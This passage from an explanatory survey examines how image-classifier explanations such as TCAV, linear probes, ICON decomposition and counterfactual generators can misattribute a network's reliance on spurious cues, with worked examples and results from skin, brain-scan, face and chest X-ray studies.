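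As a negative control, the researchers trained a classifier on shuffled melanoma labels, so that there was nothing to learn. Its largest TCAV effect was still 83% of the typical largest effect for real melanoma classifiers, above the 25% limit they had set in advance. The control's logits had a standard deviation of only 0.12 across images, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the real classifiers, but TCAV counts only the sign of each slope, so a shallow slope counts as much as a steep one. The study's other methods, which take size into account, stayed well under the limit on the raw logits but exceeded it once the researchers rescaled each classifier's outputs to the same spread.

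## How the choice of concepts shapes the result

An investigator must choose which concepts to score, and her choice can mislead her. She may miss the real cue because it isn't on her list, or blame a concept that merely tends to accompany it. These mistakes often occur together. Suppose a network for knee X-rays relies on a hospital's text tag, and the hospital treats mostly elderly patients. If the list includes "elderly patient" but not "tag", age may get a high score, and the investigator will look for a fault in how the network uses age.

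### Information that a layer holds and the classifier ignores

The CAV usually comes from a linear classifier, also called a linear probe, and researchers often use the probe's accuracy as a separate concept score. But a layer can hold a lot of information that never affects the output.

ToyBrains, a simulation used in *ICON decomposition*, draws small images of coloured shapes according to a causal graph that the researchers specify. Thirteen of its concepts alter the image but are unrelated to the label. Since the researchers control the graph, they can vary one concept at a time and measure how much of a layer's variance it explains. Two layers before the output, the 13 irrelevant concepts accounted for 72 to 84% of total concept importance, depending on the scenario. At the output, they accounted for 1 to 2%. A probe on the earlier layer could have detected many of them, although the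 networks' decisions hardly depended on them.

TCAV's derivative guards against this, but only if the concept vector doesn't also include the direction of a second concept. Suppose a layer has one unit that responds to horses and one that responds to grass. Photographs of horses, which mostly stand in fields, have average activations of (5, 6), and random photographs average (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), so a CAV for "horse" based on the averages is (0.6, 0.8). If the rest of the network computes the score for "pasture" as 2a₂, which doesn't depend on the horse unit, the sensitivity to "horse" is still 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for every image. The TCAV score is therefore 1, entirely because of the vector's grass component.

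### Concept vectors fitted without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, devised a way to estimate how much of a probe's accuracy comes from such companions. They used a standard ImageNet network and 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings. For each object they did the following:

1. Train a probe on 50 images that contain the object and 50 that don't.
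2. Run the probe on more images without the object, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing it.
3. Train a second probe to separate these false alarms from the original 50 images without the object.
4. Test both probes on 200 new images, half of which contain the object.

The second "horse" probe was trained without any images of horses, yet the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The vectors of the two probes were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often appear in the same room, had a cosine of 0.44.

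This doesn't prove that the ordinary probes relied on backgrounds. A false alarm for "horse" might show a cow, whose legs and coat resemble a horse's, so part of the similarity may come from the animal itself. In a further experiment that separates the two explanations better, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues kept the objects in the test images but replaced the backgrounds with random ones. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, which is close to guessing. Some of the fall may be because pasted backgrounds look odd, but maps of what the probes responded to also pointed to the surroundings. The probe for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and the one for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene.

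A step along the "dog" vector raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with near 50% for most other classes. In some late layers, however, dog breeds did not stand out in this way. The researchers attribute this to a poorly aligned vector, since concepts generally get easier to separate in later layers. They warn against choosing a layer by probe accuracy alone.

One of their remedies is to train the probe to match the outline of the object. The accuracy of probes trained this way fell only 4 points when the backgrounds changed, from 63% to 59%, though they were much less accurate to begin with. This remedy can't be used for global cues such as blur, brightness and stain, which have no outline. These cues can still occur alongside other features. For example, blurred photographs from a search engine may also be darker than average or show more moving subjects. If software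 can add the cue, the investigator can use the same photographs with and without it, which keeps subject and lighting the same in both sets. However, the vector may then represent the software's blur more closely than a camera's.

### Scoring all the concepts together

Probes and CAVs test one concept at a time. *ICON decomposition* argues that this is why they give credit to concepts that are merely correlated with the relevant one, and proposes dividing a layer's variance among all the concepts jointly. ICON stands for Independent Canonical Concepts.

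The method needs an audit set of images that are labelled for every concept on the list and were not used in training. H is a table of the layer's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. C is a table with the same rows and a column for each concept, plus one for the true label, which ICON treats as another concept. The method first puts every column on the same scale.

**Step 1** looks for patterns that the two tables share. It uses partial least squares, which picks a weight for each unit (the vector u) and a weight for each concept (the vector v) so as to maximise

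Cov(Hu, Cv), with u and v of length 1.

Hu is then a weighted mix of units that rises and falls with Cv, a weighted mix of concepts. The method subtracts this pair from the tables and repeats, stopping when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.

**Step 2** divides the variance of each mix of units among the concepts. It ranks the concepts by their squared weights in v and adds them to a regression one at a time, from the largest weight to the smallest. A concept gets credit only for variance that the concepts before it have not already explained. If ΔSS(i, k) is the extra variance that concept k explains in the i-th mix, and γ(i) holds the strength with which each unit follows that mix, the importance of concept k is

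Imp(k) = Σ_i ‖γ(i)‖² · ΔSS(i, k) / Var(H)

and the importances satisfy

Σ_k Imp(k) + unexplained share = 1.

Suppose a layer contains a single pattern, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the hospital tag. The tag has a correlation of 0.6 with age, and age is related to the pattern only through the tag, so age has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 with the pattern. Taken separately, the tag explains 0.8² = 64% of the pattern's variance and age explains 0.48² = 23%. Under ICON's rule, the tag comes first and gets 64%. Age then gets 0% because it explains none of the remaining 36%.

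The rule is a convention: if age went first, it would get 23% and the tag 41%, and the overall fit would be equally good. *ICON decomposition* acknowledges that the data cannot determine which concept shared variance belongs to, and it favours the dominant concept because that reduces false alarms. The drawback is that a real but weaker cue may get too little credit when it overlaps with a stronger one.

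The example also shows that the scores depend on which concepts are listed. Without "tag", age would come first and score 23% again. Scoring concepts jointly avoids crediting those that merely occur alongside the real cue only if the real cue is also on the list.

### How ICON did when the answer was known

In ToyBrains, 15 of the 100 concepts affect the image, so the true importance of the other 85 is zero. Sixty of those 85 still correlate with a concept that does affect the image. The team trained 90 networks and gave each method 500 images and 30 concepts. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, so 0 means perfect recovery and 1 means total disagreement. The comparison covered seven other methods, including probes, two kinds of CAV and several standard ways of ranking variables in a regression.

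| Layer | ICON's error | Error of the best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (each concept in its own regression) |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (loss of fit when one concept leaves a joint regression) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (loss of fit when one concept leaves a joint regression) |

Most of the difference came from companions and from the two confounders, which influence both image and label. When the correlation between the irrelevant concepts and the real ones rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that probes gave to the irrelevant concepts grew 8 to 12 times, while the importance ICON gave them hardly changed. At the output, where there is only one number per image to explain, an ordinary regression with all the concepts did slightly better than ICON. Scoring the concepts jointly therefore seems to matter more there than ICON's particular method,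 which helps in layers with hundreds or thousands of units.

ICON's margin over probes and CAVs is harder to judge because the simulation defines true importance as a share of the layer's variance, which is also what ICON estimates. Probes measure accuracy and CAVs measure the direction of a slope, so part of their error reflects only a difference of scale, as the paper points out.

The test on skin images depends less on scale. The team pasted a dark microscope-lens border onto a share of the melanoma images and trained ten networks, varying that share from 0% to 90%. At 90%, the lens contributed 7 percentage points to the network's accuracy. The lens's share of the total importance that ICON assigned at the output to everything on the list rose from about 0% to 43% across the ten networks.

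The team then audited the clean network, which was trained without lens images, on sets of images in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The importance the probe assigned to the lens also rose, to as much as 12% of the total across nine artifacts and nine diagnoses, where an even split would give each about 6%. ICON's score for the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers. Because the network did not change, the rise in the probe's score came from the audit images alone.

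The team used a second artifact, a timestamp, to test whether the methods credit a concept that merely appears alongside a real cue. No network had seen the timestamp in training. The team added it to images that already contained the lens and audited a network that relied on the lens. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%. One kind of CAV gave it about 9%, and the standard kind gave it between 0.5% and 11%, depending on the audit set.

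The paper assumes that an artifact has zero true importance to a network that has never seen it, but a network can respond to something new. A dark border might resemble a feature it learned from other images and shift the melanoma score. Pasting the lens onto ordinary images and recording the clean network's output would show whether this happens. ICON also lets the true label compete with the concepts. If lens and melanoma coincide almost perfectly in the audit set, ICON might assign the lens's importance to the label even when the network really uses the lens. The team measured ICON's response to real reliance only on an audit set with a correlation of 0.30, so this risk remains untested.

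Further tests also supported ICON's results on brain scans, where nobody had planted a cue. A network identified binge drinkers with 60% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. When the team retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53%. For a network that predicts age, a probe ranked employment status as the most important concept after age itself. ICON gave employment status almost no importance, and a statistical test found no significant link between it and the prediction after controlling for age and the other leading concepts.

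### Different example images, different explanation

When Adebayo and colleagues left the planted cues off their list of concepts, the scores for ordinary concepts looked the same in classifiers that relied on the cues and classifiers that did not. Investigators usually omit a cue unintentionally, because they take their list from a collection of images that somebody else has labelled.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained the same scene classifier with two such collections, ADE20k and Pascal. They first used a regression that predicts the classifier's output from the concepts labelled in each image. For the class "hockey arena", the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", "dog" was a top concept with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

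Another test used a method that labels single units in the network with the concept that activates them most. Of 123 units, 60 got very different labels when the method used ADE20k than when it used Pascal. One unit was labeled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

CAVs also depended on the collection, even for concepts that both collections label. For 32 such concepts, the vectors from the two collections had an average cosine of about 0.08, so they were almost unrelated. Each vector separated its concept well within its own collection, so poor fit doesn't explain the difference. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is the different make-up of the collections. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Sampling noise may also contribute, since vectors from two halves of one collection would differ somewhat too. Either way, describing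 a vector as "the CAV for dog" is incomplete without identifying the photographs it came from.

They advise choosing images that resemble the classifier's training data. This is sensible for subject matter and image quality, but risky for the cue. If a hospital's tag was associated with one diagnosis in training, images that closely match the training data would reproduce that link. The skin test showed that a strong link between cue and label makes probes report artifacts the network never learned. A better audit set would look like the training data but contain the suspected cue equally often in every class.

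Ramaswamy and colleagues raise another doubt about the concept lists in common use: the concepts can be harder to recognise than the classes they are supposed to explain. An explanation such as "bathroom, because of toilet, shower and bathtub" suggests that the network detects the objects and infers the room. But when they trained linear classifiers on a network's features, each of these objects was harder to recognise than the room. On a precision scale from 0 to 100%, the median was 7.6% for the concepts in the larger collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, and 37.5% for the scene classes. They recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. That may be too strict, because several unreliable signs can together support a reliable conclusion. Global cues would often pass the test anyway, since Kim and colleagues found colours easy to separate at every layer.

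### The images that lack the concept

A CAV depends on two sets of images, and researchers tend to give the non-concept set less thought. An earlier paper from the group that proposed α-TCAV works out how much it matters. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat the CAV as a random quantity that depends on which images happen to be in the sets. For a CAV that is the difference between the two averages, they derive

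mean = μ_c − μ_n

covariance = Σ_c / n_c + Σ_n / n_n

where μ is the average activation of all the images that could have been in a set, Σ is their spread and n is the number of images used. The subscript c stands for concept images and n for non-concept images. The two averages enter the first formula with equal weight, so moving the non-concept average changes the vector as much as moving the concept average.

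In the horse example, the investigator can keep the same horse photographs and the same network, and change only what she compares the horses with.

| Non-concept images | Average activations | CAV for "horse" | Sensitivity of "pasture" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | (2, 2) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.6 |
| Lawns, with as much grass as the horse photographs | (2, 6) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Meadows, with more grass than the horse photographs | (2, 10) | (0.6, −0.8) | −1.6 |

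Random photographs, meadows and lawns all satisfy the usual instruction to collect images without horses. Yet switching from random photographs to meadows moves the TCAV score from 1 to 0, and only the lawns correctly show that the classifier's score does not depend on horses.

Schnoor and colleagues demonstrate the danger with an attack on a small image classifier. They choose whether each of three classes should have mostly positive or mostly negative sensitivities, then search for a vector that produces this pattern. The attack works directly on the activations, and they present it as a worst case. It shows that a suitable vector exists, but not that someone could find real photographs that produce it.

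The first formula also affects the common practice of checking one CAV method against another. Schnoor and colleagues prove that two recent methods, PatternCAV and FastCAV, produce vectors that point in the same direction and differ only in length. Ridge regression gives nearly the same direction when its penalty is large. TCAV scores computed with PatternCAV and FastCAV are therefore guaranteed to agree, so an investigator learns nothing new by comparing them.

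The more common check is to refit the CAV with fresh random images. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls in inverse proportion to the number of random images. Experiments on photographs, text, tables and combinations of text and images are consistent with this.

In most of their experiments, however, the variance of the TCAV score soon stopped falling, no matter how many random images they added. The cause is images whose sensitivity is practically zero, because the sign of that sensitivity is close to random. α-TCAV is meant to fix this problem, but their own remedy is to average scores from several runs. With 2,000 random images, fitting 20 CAVs on 100 images each and averaging the scores is better than fitting one CAV on all 2,000, because the variance of the average is inversely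 proportional to the number of runs. But for a stable vector, for instance to remove a concept from a network, it is better to use as many images as possible in a single fit.

These results hold the concept images fixed, so they leave out the variation that comes from choosing those images. The covariance formula of Schnoor and colleagues shows how large it can be. With 50 concept images and 50 random images of the same spread Σ, the covariance is Σ/50 + Σ/50 = 0.04Σ. Using 5,000 random images reduces it only to Σ/50 + Σ/5,000 = 0.0202Σ. About half of the original covariance comes from the concept images, so adding random images cannot remove it and refitting with new ones cannot reveal it. Refitting also cannot reveal a poor choice of what to compare the concept with, because an investigator who draws a thousand samples from the same meadows will keep getting the same wrong answer.

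### What an unexplained share can reveal

Unlike probes and CAVs, ICON gives a sign when the list of concepts is incomplete, because it reports the share of variance that the list doesn't explain. For the network that predicts age from brain scans, true age explained about 77% of the variance in the output, the other 30 concepts explained less than 1%, and about 22% was unexplained.

Errors in the network's age predictions are a more ordinary explanation for the 22% than a hidden shortcut, though a shortcut is possible. These errors count as unexplained unless something else on the list accounts for them. The network's predictions captured about 75% of the variation in age, so its errors alone should leave roughly a quarter unexplained. The errors must come from something in the scans, which may be a scanner artifact or real differences in how brains age.

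The skin networks show that the size of the unexplained share is a poor indicator of a shortcut. At the output, the share was about 55% for the clean network and 42% for a network that relied on the lens. It was smaller for the second network because the lens was on the concept list and accounted for part of the output. In the hidden layers, the share was about 80% or more for both. A more informative experiment would remove the lens from the list and measure whether the share rises more for the network that uses it, but the paper doesn't report one.

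*ICON decomposition* also notes that the unexplained share combines concepts missing from the list with listed concepts that the layer encodes nonlinearly. From this share, the investigator can tell that something is missing but not what. She still chooses the concepts, the audit images and how large the share must be before it is worth worrying about.

### Generated examples and concept banks

Concept lists are short partly because collecting images for each concept takes work. Text-to-image generators could remove that obstacle, since an investigator would only have to type the concept's name. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 41 concepts, three generators and four image classifiers in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*.

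The vectors from generated and real images agreed only partly, with average cosines of 0.54 to 0.59 depending on the generator. Agreement varied widely by concept: it was 0.70 to 0.82 for "guitarist" but 0.16 to 0.31 for "cast iron". The generated images were also less varied. At every set size, two sets of generated images for the same concept gave more similar vectors than two sets of real ones. An investigator who judged vectors by how well they reproduce would therefore prefer the generated images because they cover less of the concept's real-world variety.

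To compare the scores, Astolfi and colleagues used an image editor to remove each concept from pictures of a related class, such as grass from pictures of golf balls. The importance score fell by 0.031 on average with vectors from real images, but by only 0.013 to 0.016 with vectors from generated ones.

When a generator produces the example images, the investigator chooses them through the wording of a prompt. The team's prompt for textures encourages "rich, colorful surfaces", so if the non-concept images are ordinary photographs, a vector for "striped" could partly represent strong colour. That would make it harder to tell whether a classifier relies on texture or on colour. The investigator's choice of concept name and generator can also introduce unintended features.

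When example images are easy to generate, a tester can check a whole bank of concepts. In *Discover and Cure*, Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) built such a bank by prompting Stable Diffusion with concept names, and added a way to pick out concepts that may be spurious. Their method, DISC, assumes that a spurious cue appears in only some images of a class, as beds do in photographs of cats, while a real feature such as the cat's body shape appears in all of them.

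DISC clusters the training images of each class and combines one cluster from every class into an "environment". For each environment, it calculates how strongly training on those images alone would tie a concept's vector to a class. The concept's suspicion score is the variance of that tie across environments. If the tie between "bed" and "cat" is 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 in four environments, the score is 0.16. If the tie between the shape of a cat and "cat" is 0.5 in all four, the score is 0, and DISC treats the shape as a legitimate feature. DISC then mixes pictures of beds into the training images of dogs, so that beds no longer indicate cats.

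The method fails if a cue never varies. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if every cat in the training data lay on a bed, nothing could tell the bed from the cat. Adebayo and colleagues created much the same situation when they pasted the hospital tag onto every image of one class. In practice, the same problem would arise if a hospital used one scanner for all its patients with a certain disease.

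A bank also determines the non-concept images, because DISC draws them at random from the other entries. Adding twenty outdoor scenes would therefore change the vector for "bed", even if the pictures of beds stayed the same. A longer bank is less likely to omit the real cue, but people have trouble with long lists. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked participants to tick the concepts they could see in an image. Participants found 72% of the concepts present when the list had 8 concepts and 57% when it had 32. The investigator still decides which names go into the bank, how many clusters to form and how many of the top-ranked concepts to follow up.

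### Concepts discovered without labels

Some methods find concepts without a predefined list. They cut images of a class into patches, group the patches that produce similar activations, and treat each group as a candidate concept with its own vector. This can reveal a cue nobody thought of, such as hospital tags, which might form a group of their own.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that a vector discovered without labels has no name, so researchers have to examine it before using it. This partly protects them against confirmation bias. A vector fitted to pictures of horses is already named "horse", and researchers seldom check whether the name is accurate.

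The investigator still chooses which images to search, how to divide them and how many groups to form. Patches work better for tags and textures than for cues such as uneven lighting, which can be seen only by comparing one side of an image with the other. She also has to name what she finds. A group of dark patches might represent night, indoor scenes or underexposure, and a vector computed from the group will combine all three if they occur together in her photographs. To test whether darkness itself affects the classifier's score, she has to darken a photograph, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score changes.

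## Changing one named attribute and measuring the response

Darkening a photograph and comparing the classifier's scores before and after is an intervention, so any change in the score must come from the darkening. If the comparison is instead between photographs that were already dark and others that were bright, a difference in scores could have another cause, because the two groups may differ in other ways too.

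*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bicycle classifier trained on photographs in which bicycles and cars usually appear together. The classifier may still recognise bicycles by their frames and wheels alone. Photographs with cars would then get higher bicycle scores on average, because more of them contain bicycles, but erasing the cars would not change the scores.

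### The causal concept effect

Write f(I) for the classifier's output on image I, and let C be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. The causal concept effect is

CaCE = E[ f(I) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(I) | do(C = 0) ]

E stands for the average over images. The notation do(C = 1), from the theory of causal inference, means that someone sets the concept to "present" and leaves everything else alone. The plain conditional difference looks almost the same:

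ConExp = E[ f(I) | C = 1 ] − E[ f(I) | C = 0 ]

It averages over images that already had the concept and images that already lacked it, along with whatever else distinguishes the two groups.

If f is a probability, a causal concept effect of 0.3 means that switching the concept on raises the probability by 30 percentage points on average. The effect therefore measures how much the concept changes the output, which a TCAV score does not. The spurious score also uses an intervention, but it counts only the images whose prediction changes to the class tied to the cue, so it misses changes too small to flip a prediction.

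### Coloured bars, pasted objects and blond hair

To compare these measures, Goyal and colleagues needed a concept they could switch exactly. They drew pictures of a single horizontal or vertical bar and trained a small network to tell the two classes apart. The concept was the bar's colour, red or green. They varied the share of red bars in each class to control how strongly colour was linked to class, and recoloured the test bars to measure colour's true effect on the network's output.

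| Red bars among horizontal / vertical ones | True effect | Plain difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row the plain difference was 0.21, even though the network ignored colour. With classes of equal size, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal, so a network that judges orientation perfectly and ignores colour will show a difference of 0.20. The same calculation gives about 0.65, 0.96 and 0.98 for the other rows, all within 0.05 of the measured values. The plain difference therefore reflects the make-up of the data, and would have been much the same if the network had ignored colour in every row.

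TCAV scores can't be compared directly with the true effects, because random vectors score about 0.5 on average. Still, the score of 0.76 suggests an influence where there was none, and TCAV gave the same score, 0.96, for true effects of 0.39 and 0.47. On a dataset where 90% of the bars in one class and 10% in the other were red, the network again learned to ignore colour, but the TCAV score was 1.0. When Goyal and colleagues balanced the colours across the classes, TCAV correctly gave colour no importance. They suspect that the correlation between colour and class caused the error. The vector for "red" probably also partly represented "horizontal", much as a vector for "horse" can partly represent grass.

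For a harder test, they pasted a cut-out object, always at the same size and in the same place, onto photographs of bathrooms and showers. They chose these two classes because they are hard to tell apart; when classes were easier to distinguish, the classifiers tended to ignore the object and the true effect was zero. When 60% of bathrooms and 40% of showers contained the object, the true effect was 0.13, the plain difference was 0.23 and the TCAV score was 0.72. When 99% of bathrooms and 1% of showers contained it, the figures were 0.69, 0.84 and 1.00.

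The last of these tests used celebrity photographs and a classifier that distinguishes women from men. Goyal and colleagues selected the training images so that blond hair was more common among the women. Nobody can recolour hair in a photograph perfectly, so they took their reference values from StarGAN, an image generator known for realistic hair edits. When 60% of the women and 40% of the men were blond, the reference effect was 0.05, the plain difference was 0.15 and the TCAV score was 0.76. When the shares were 99% and 1%, the reference effect was 0.52, the plain difference was 0.75 and the TCAV score was 1.00.

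### A generator in place of the intervention

Most attributes, unlike the colour of bars, cannot be changed by a simple program. Goyal and colleagues instead use a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the latent. The decoder rebuilds the image from the latent, the class label and the value of the concept. Because the decoder receives the concept separately, the latent does not have to contain it, and changing the concept's value should change only that attribute of the image.

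They use this generator in two ways. To sample pairs, they draw a random latent, decode it once with the concept on and once with it off, and compare the classifier's outputs on the two pictures. To edit real images, they encode a photograph, decode it with the concept flipped, and compare the classifier's outputs on the original and the edited version. Sampling gives only an average for a class, while editing also works for chosen images, such as those the classifier got wrong. In one example, a classifier trained on data in which 95% of women and 5% of men wore glasses assigned a photograph a 0.88 probability of showing a woman. The probability fell to 0.40 when the generator removed the glasses.

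| Planted cue and its share in the two classes | Reference effect | Sampled pairs | Edited real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar colour, 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Bar colour, 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Pasted object, 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Pasted object, 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Blond hair, 99% / 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Blond hair, 99% / 50% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

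Sampled pairs came close to the reference every time. Editing real images gave a badly wrong estimate of 0.04 in the second row. An investigator would conclude from it that colour hardly mattered, even though recolouring the bars changed the probability by 39 points.

One possible cause is that the encoder stored the colour in the latent anyway. The decoder could then take the colour from the latent instead of the flipped value, so the "edited" bar would keep its old colour. A randomly drawn latent doesn't come from any picture, so it has no old colour to preserve. Editing also compares a real photograph with a generated one, so any blur the generator adds counts as part of the concept's effect. The good results for hair are weaker evidence than they look, because the StarGAN reference also came from editing the same test photographs and may share some of these errors.

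Goyal and colleagues propose two checks for cases where the true effect is unknown. The **known effect** check treats the class label itself as the concept and tests whether changing it strongly changes the classifier's output. The **null effect** check assigns a meaningless concept to a random half of the images and tests whether its effect is near zero. They ran both on handwritten digits in which each digit tended to have its own colour. Their score for this task averages the absolute change in probability over ten classes, so its maximum is 2/10 = 0.2, reached when all the probability moves from one digit to another. The known effect was 0.152 and the null effect was 0.003. On these digits, both ways of using the generator also gave estimates within 0.005 of the true effect of colour at all seven strengths of the planted link between digit and colour.

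A failed check, they say, suggests that the estimate is substantially wrong, while a pass doesn't prove it right. In the bars example, a generator that drew the right orientation but never changed the colour could pass both checks, yet the estimate would show no effect of colour even if the classifier used it. A stricter check for a known effect would use a planted cue of the same kind as the suspected one. A stricter null check would use a feature that correlates with the class but that the classifier is known to ignore, like colour in the first row of the bars table.

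### Edits that follow a causal graph

Sometimes an investigator wants other attributes to change along with the edited one. People's hair tends to go grey as they age, so a face aged by thirty years with its hair colour unchanged may be a poor picture of the same person at that age. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, present ImageCFGen, a method that accounts for such consequences. The researcher supplies a causal graph of the attributes, for example with an arrow from "young" to "grey hair".

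1. An encoder E turns the image x and its attributes a into a latent, z = E(x, a).
2. The program changes the chosen attribute and updates every attribute downstream of it in the graph, which gives a new list, a′.
3. A generator G draws the counterfactual, G(z, a′).

Dash and colleagues compare the edited picture with G(z, a), the image rebuilt with its attributes unchanged. Both pictures have passed through the same encoder and generator, so flaws in the rebuilding affect both. This removes one weakness of comparing the edited picture with the original photograph.

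For a classifier with two classes, 0 and 1, they define

bias = P(label changes from 0 to 1) − P(label changes from 1 to 0)

and apply it to a classifier that labels celebrity faces as attractive (1) or not (0). They sampled 10,000 test photographs and applied each edit to those that lacked the attribute in question.

| Edit | Labels changed | Share of changes towards "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
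| Brighter image | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |
| Bangs | 10.6% | 52.6% | 0.005 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |

Brightening the image changed more labels than any other edit, but about equally in both directions. As with the animals of Two4Two, the number of flips is hard to interpret without their direction. Adding pale skin to a hair-colour edit raised the bias by 0.14 for black hair, 0.12 for brown and 0.09 for blond. One sentence in the paper reverses the direction for blond hair with pale skin, but the formula and the table both give a positive bias. Nobody had planted a preference for pale skin, so there is no true value to compare these numbers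 with.

Whether editing one attribute should also change the attributes it affects depends on the question. An investigator who wants to know whether a classifier responds to wrinkles should keep hair colour fixed, but one who wants to know how it would treat the same people in old age should let their hair turn grey. The answer to the second question depends on the causal graph, and Dash and colleagues name the need for an accurate graph as a main limitation of their method. They did not edit gender, because social perceptions of it are too inconsistent to support a clear graph, and they describe the method as an early prototype unsuitable for deployment.

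### Attributes typed as text

Both of these generators need training images labelled for the attribute. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, replace the labels with text. Their system, ZOOM, combines StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces and animals, with CLIP, a network that matches images with descriptions. The user types a list of attributes. For "eyeglasses", the system subtracts CLIP's representation of "a face" from that of "a face with eyeglasses" and translates the difference into a direction in StyleGAN's internal space. It then moves a generated face along that direction, forwards or backwards within a limit, searching for the point that most changes the classifier's output. Two penalties discourage changes to the image's overall structure and to the attribute that the classifier is supposed to detect. The sensitivity to attribute i is

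h(i) = average of | f(x) − f(x edited along i) |

Unlike the causal concept effect, h uses the absolute value of the change, which discards its direction. It also comes from a search for the edit strength that changes the classifier's output most, so it is close to a worst case.

To test the method, Luo and colleagues trained an age classifier on 10,000 young people with bangs, 10,000 older people without bangs, and only 100 people from each of the other two combinations. ZOOM ranked bangs as the attribute the classifier was most sensitive to. It also recovered other planted links, including one between age and lipstick. When they used a second generator, AttGAN, which had learned 15 face attributes from labels, bangs again ranked first and the classifier appeared less sensitive to the other attributes. Luo and colleagues think this is because AttGAN's edits are cleaner, since training with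 labels separates attributes better.

The planted links were very strong. ZOOM also rescales the sensitivities before plotting them, so one attribute would have the highest bar even if the classifier relied on none of those listed. Running ZOOM on classifiers known to be free of such links, and comparing the sensitivities before rescaling, would show how large a sensitivity must be to indicate that a classifier relies on an attribute. For an ordinary eyeglasses classifier, ZOOM found that "bushy eyebrows" had the most influence. Luo and colleagues suggest that this is because glasses sit near the eyebrows, but an edit that darkens the brow might also look a little like a frame.

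ZOOM needs access to the classifier's gradients. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser (2020), in *Plausible Counterfactuals*, audited a gender classifier using only its outputs, by searching over 13 labelled face attributes. Their search balances confusing the classifier, keeping the face realistic and changing the attributes as little as possible.

### Chest X-rays with a planted link between view and diagnosis

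The most thorough test so far of edits to a global cue comes from medicine. A radiographer can take a chest X-ray with the beam passing from back to front (PA), usually with the patient standing, or from front to back (AP), which suits patients too ill to stand. The view alters the whole image, so it can't be identified from any one small region. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) deliberately linked the view to pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

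In one study, researchers selected training X-rays at ten levels of bias and trained classifiers to detect effusion at each level. At the strongest level, 81% of the PA (back-to-front) images showed effusion, compared with 0.6% of the AP (front-to-back) images. The researchers then used their generator, RadCF, to redraw every test X-ray as if it had been taken from the other side, and counted how often the diagnosis changed.

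The rate of changed diagnoses rose from 11% at the lowest level of bias to 47% at the highest, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between bias and rate. On real X-rays, the classifiers' AUROC stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, and an investigator testing only one classifier would have had little reason to find 0.72 suspicious. As a control, the team slightly flipped, shifted and recoloured the original images without changing the view. These alterations changed diagnoses at a similar rate across all ten levels, so the biased classifiers had not simply become more sensitive to any disturbance.

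Even at the lowest level, which the paper treats as free of bias, 17.9% of PA training images showed effusion, compared with only 9.9% of AP images. Some of the 11% may therefore reflect real reliance on the view, and some may come from flaws in the edits. The design is fairly robust to this uncertainty, because flaws in the generator should affect all ten levels similarly and cannot easily explain a fourfold rise.

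In a separate experiment, the team added edited X-rays to the training data so that the view no longer predicted effusion. At the strongest bias, this cut the rate of changed diagnoses from 59.3% to 11.5%, while duplicating the rare combinations of view and diagnosis cut it only to 46.8%. The team used different generators for the training images and the audit so that a classifier could not do well just by fitting one generator's quirks. Dash and colleagues used ImageCFGen for both when they retrained their attractiveness classifier. Its measured bias towards black hair with pale skin fell from 0.159 to 0.032, but some of that fall may be specific to ImageCFGen.

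### Checking what else an edit changed

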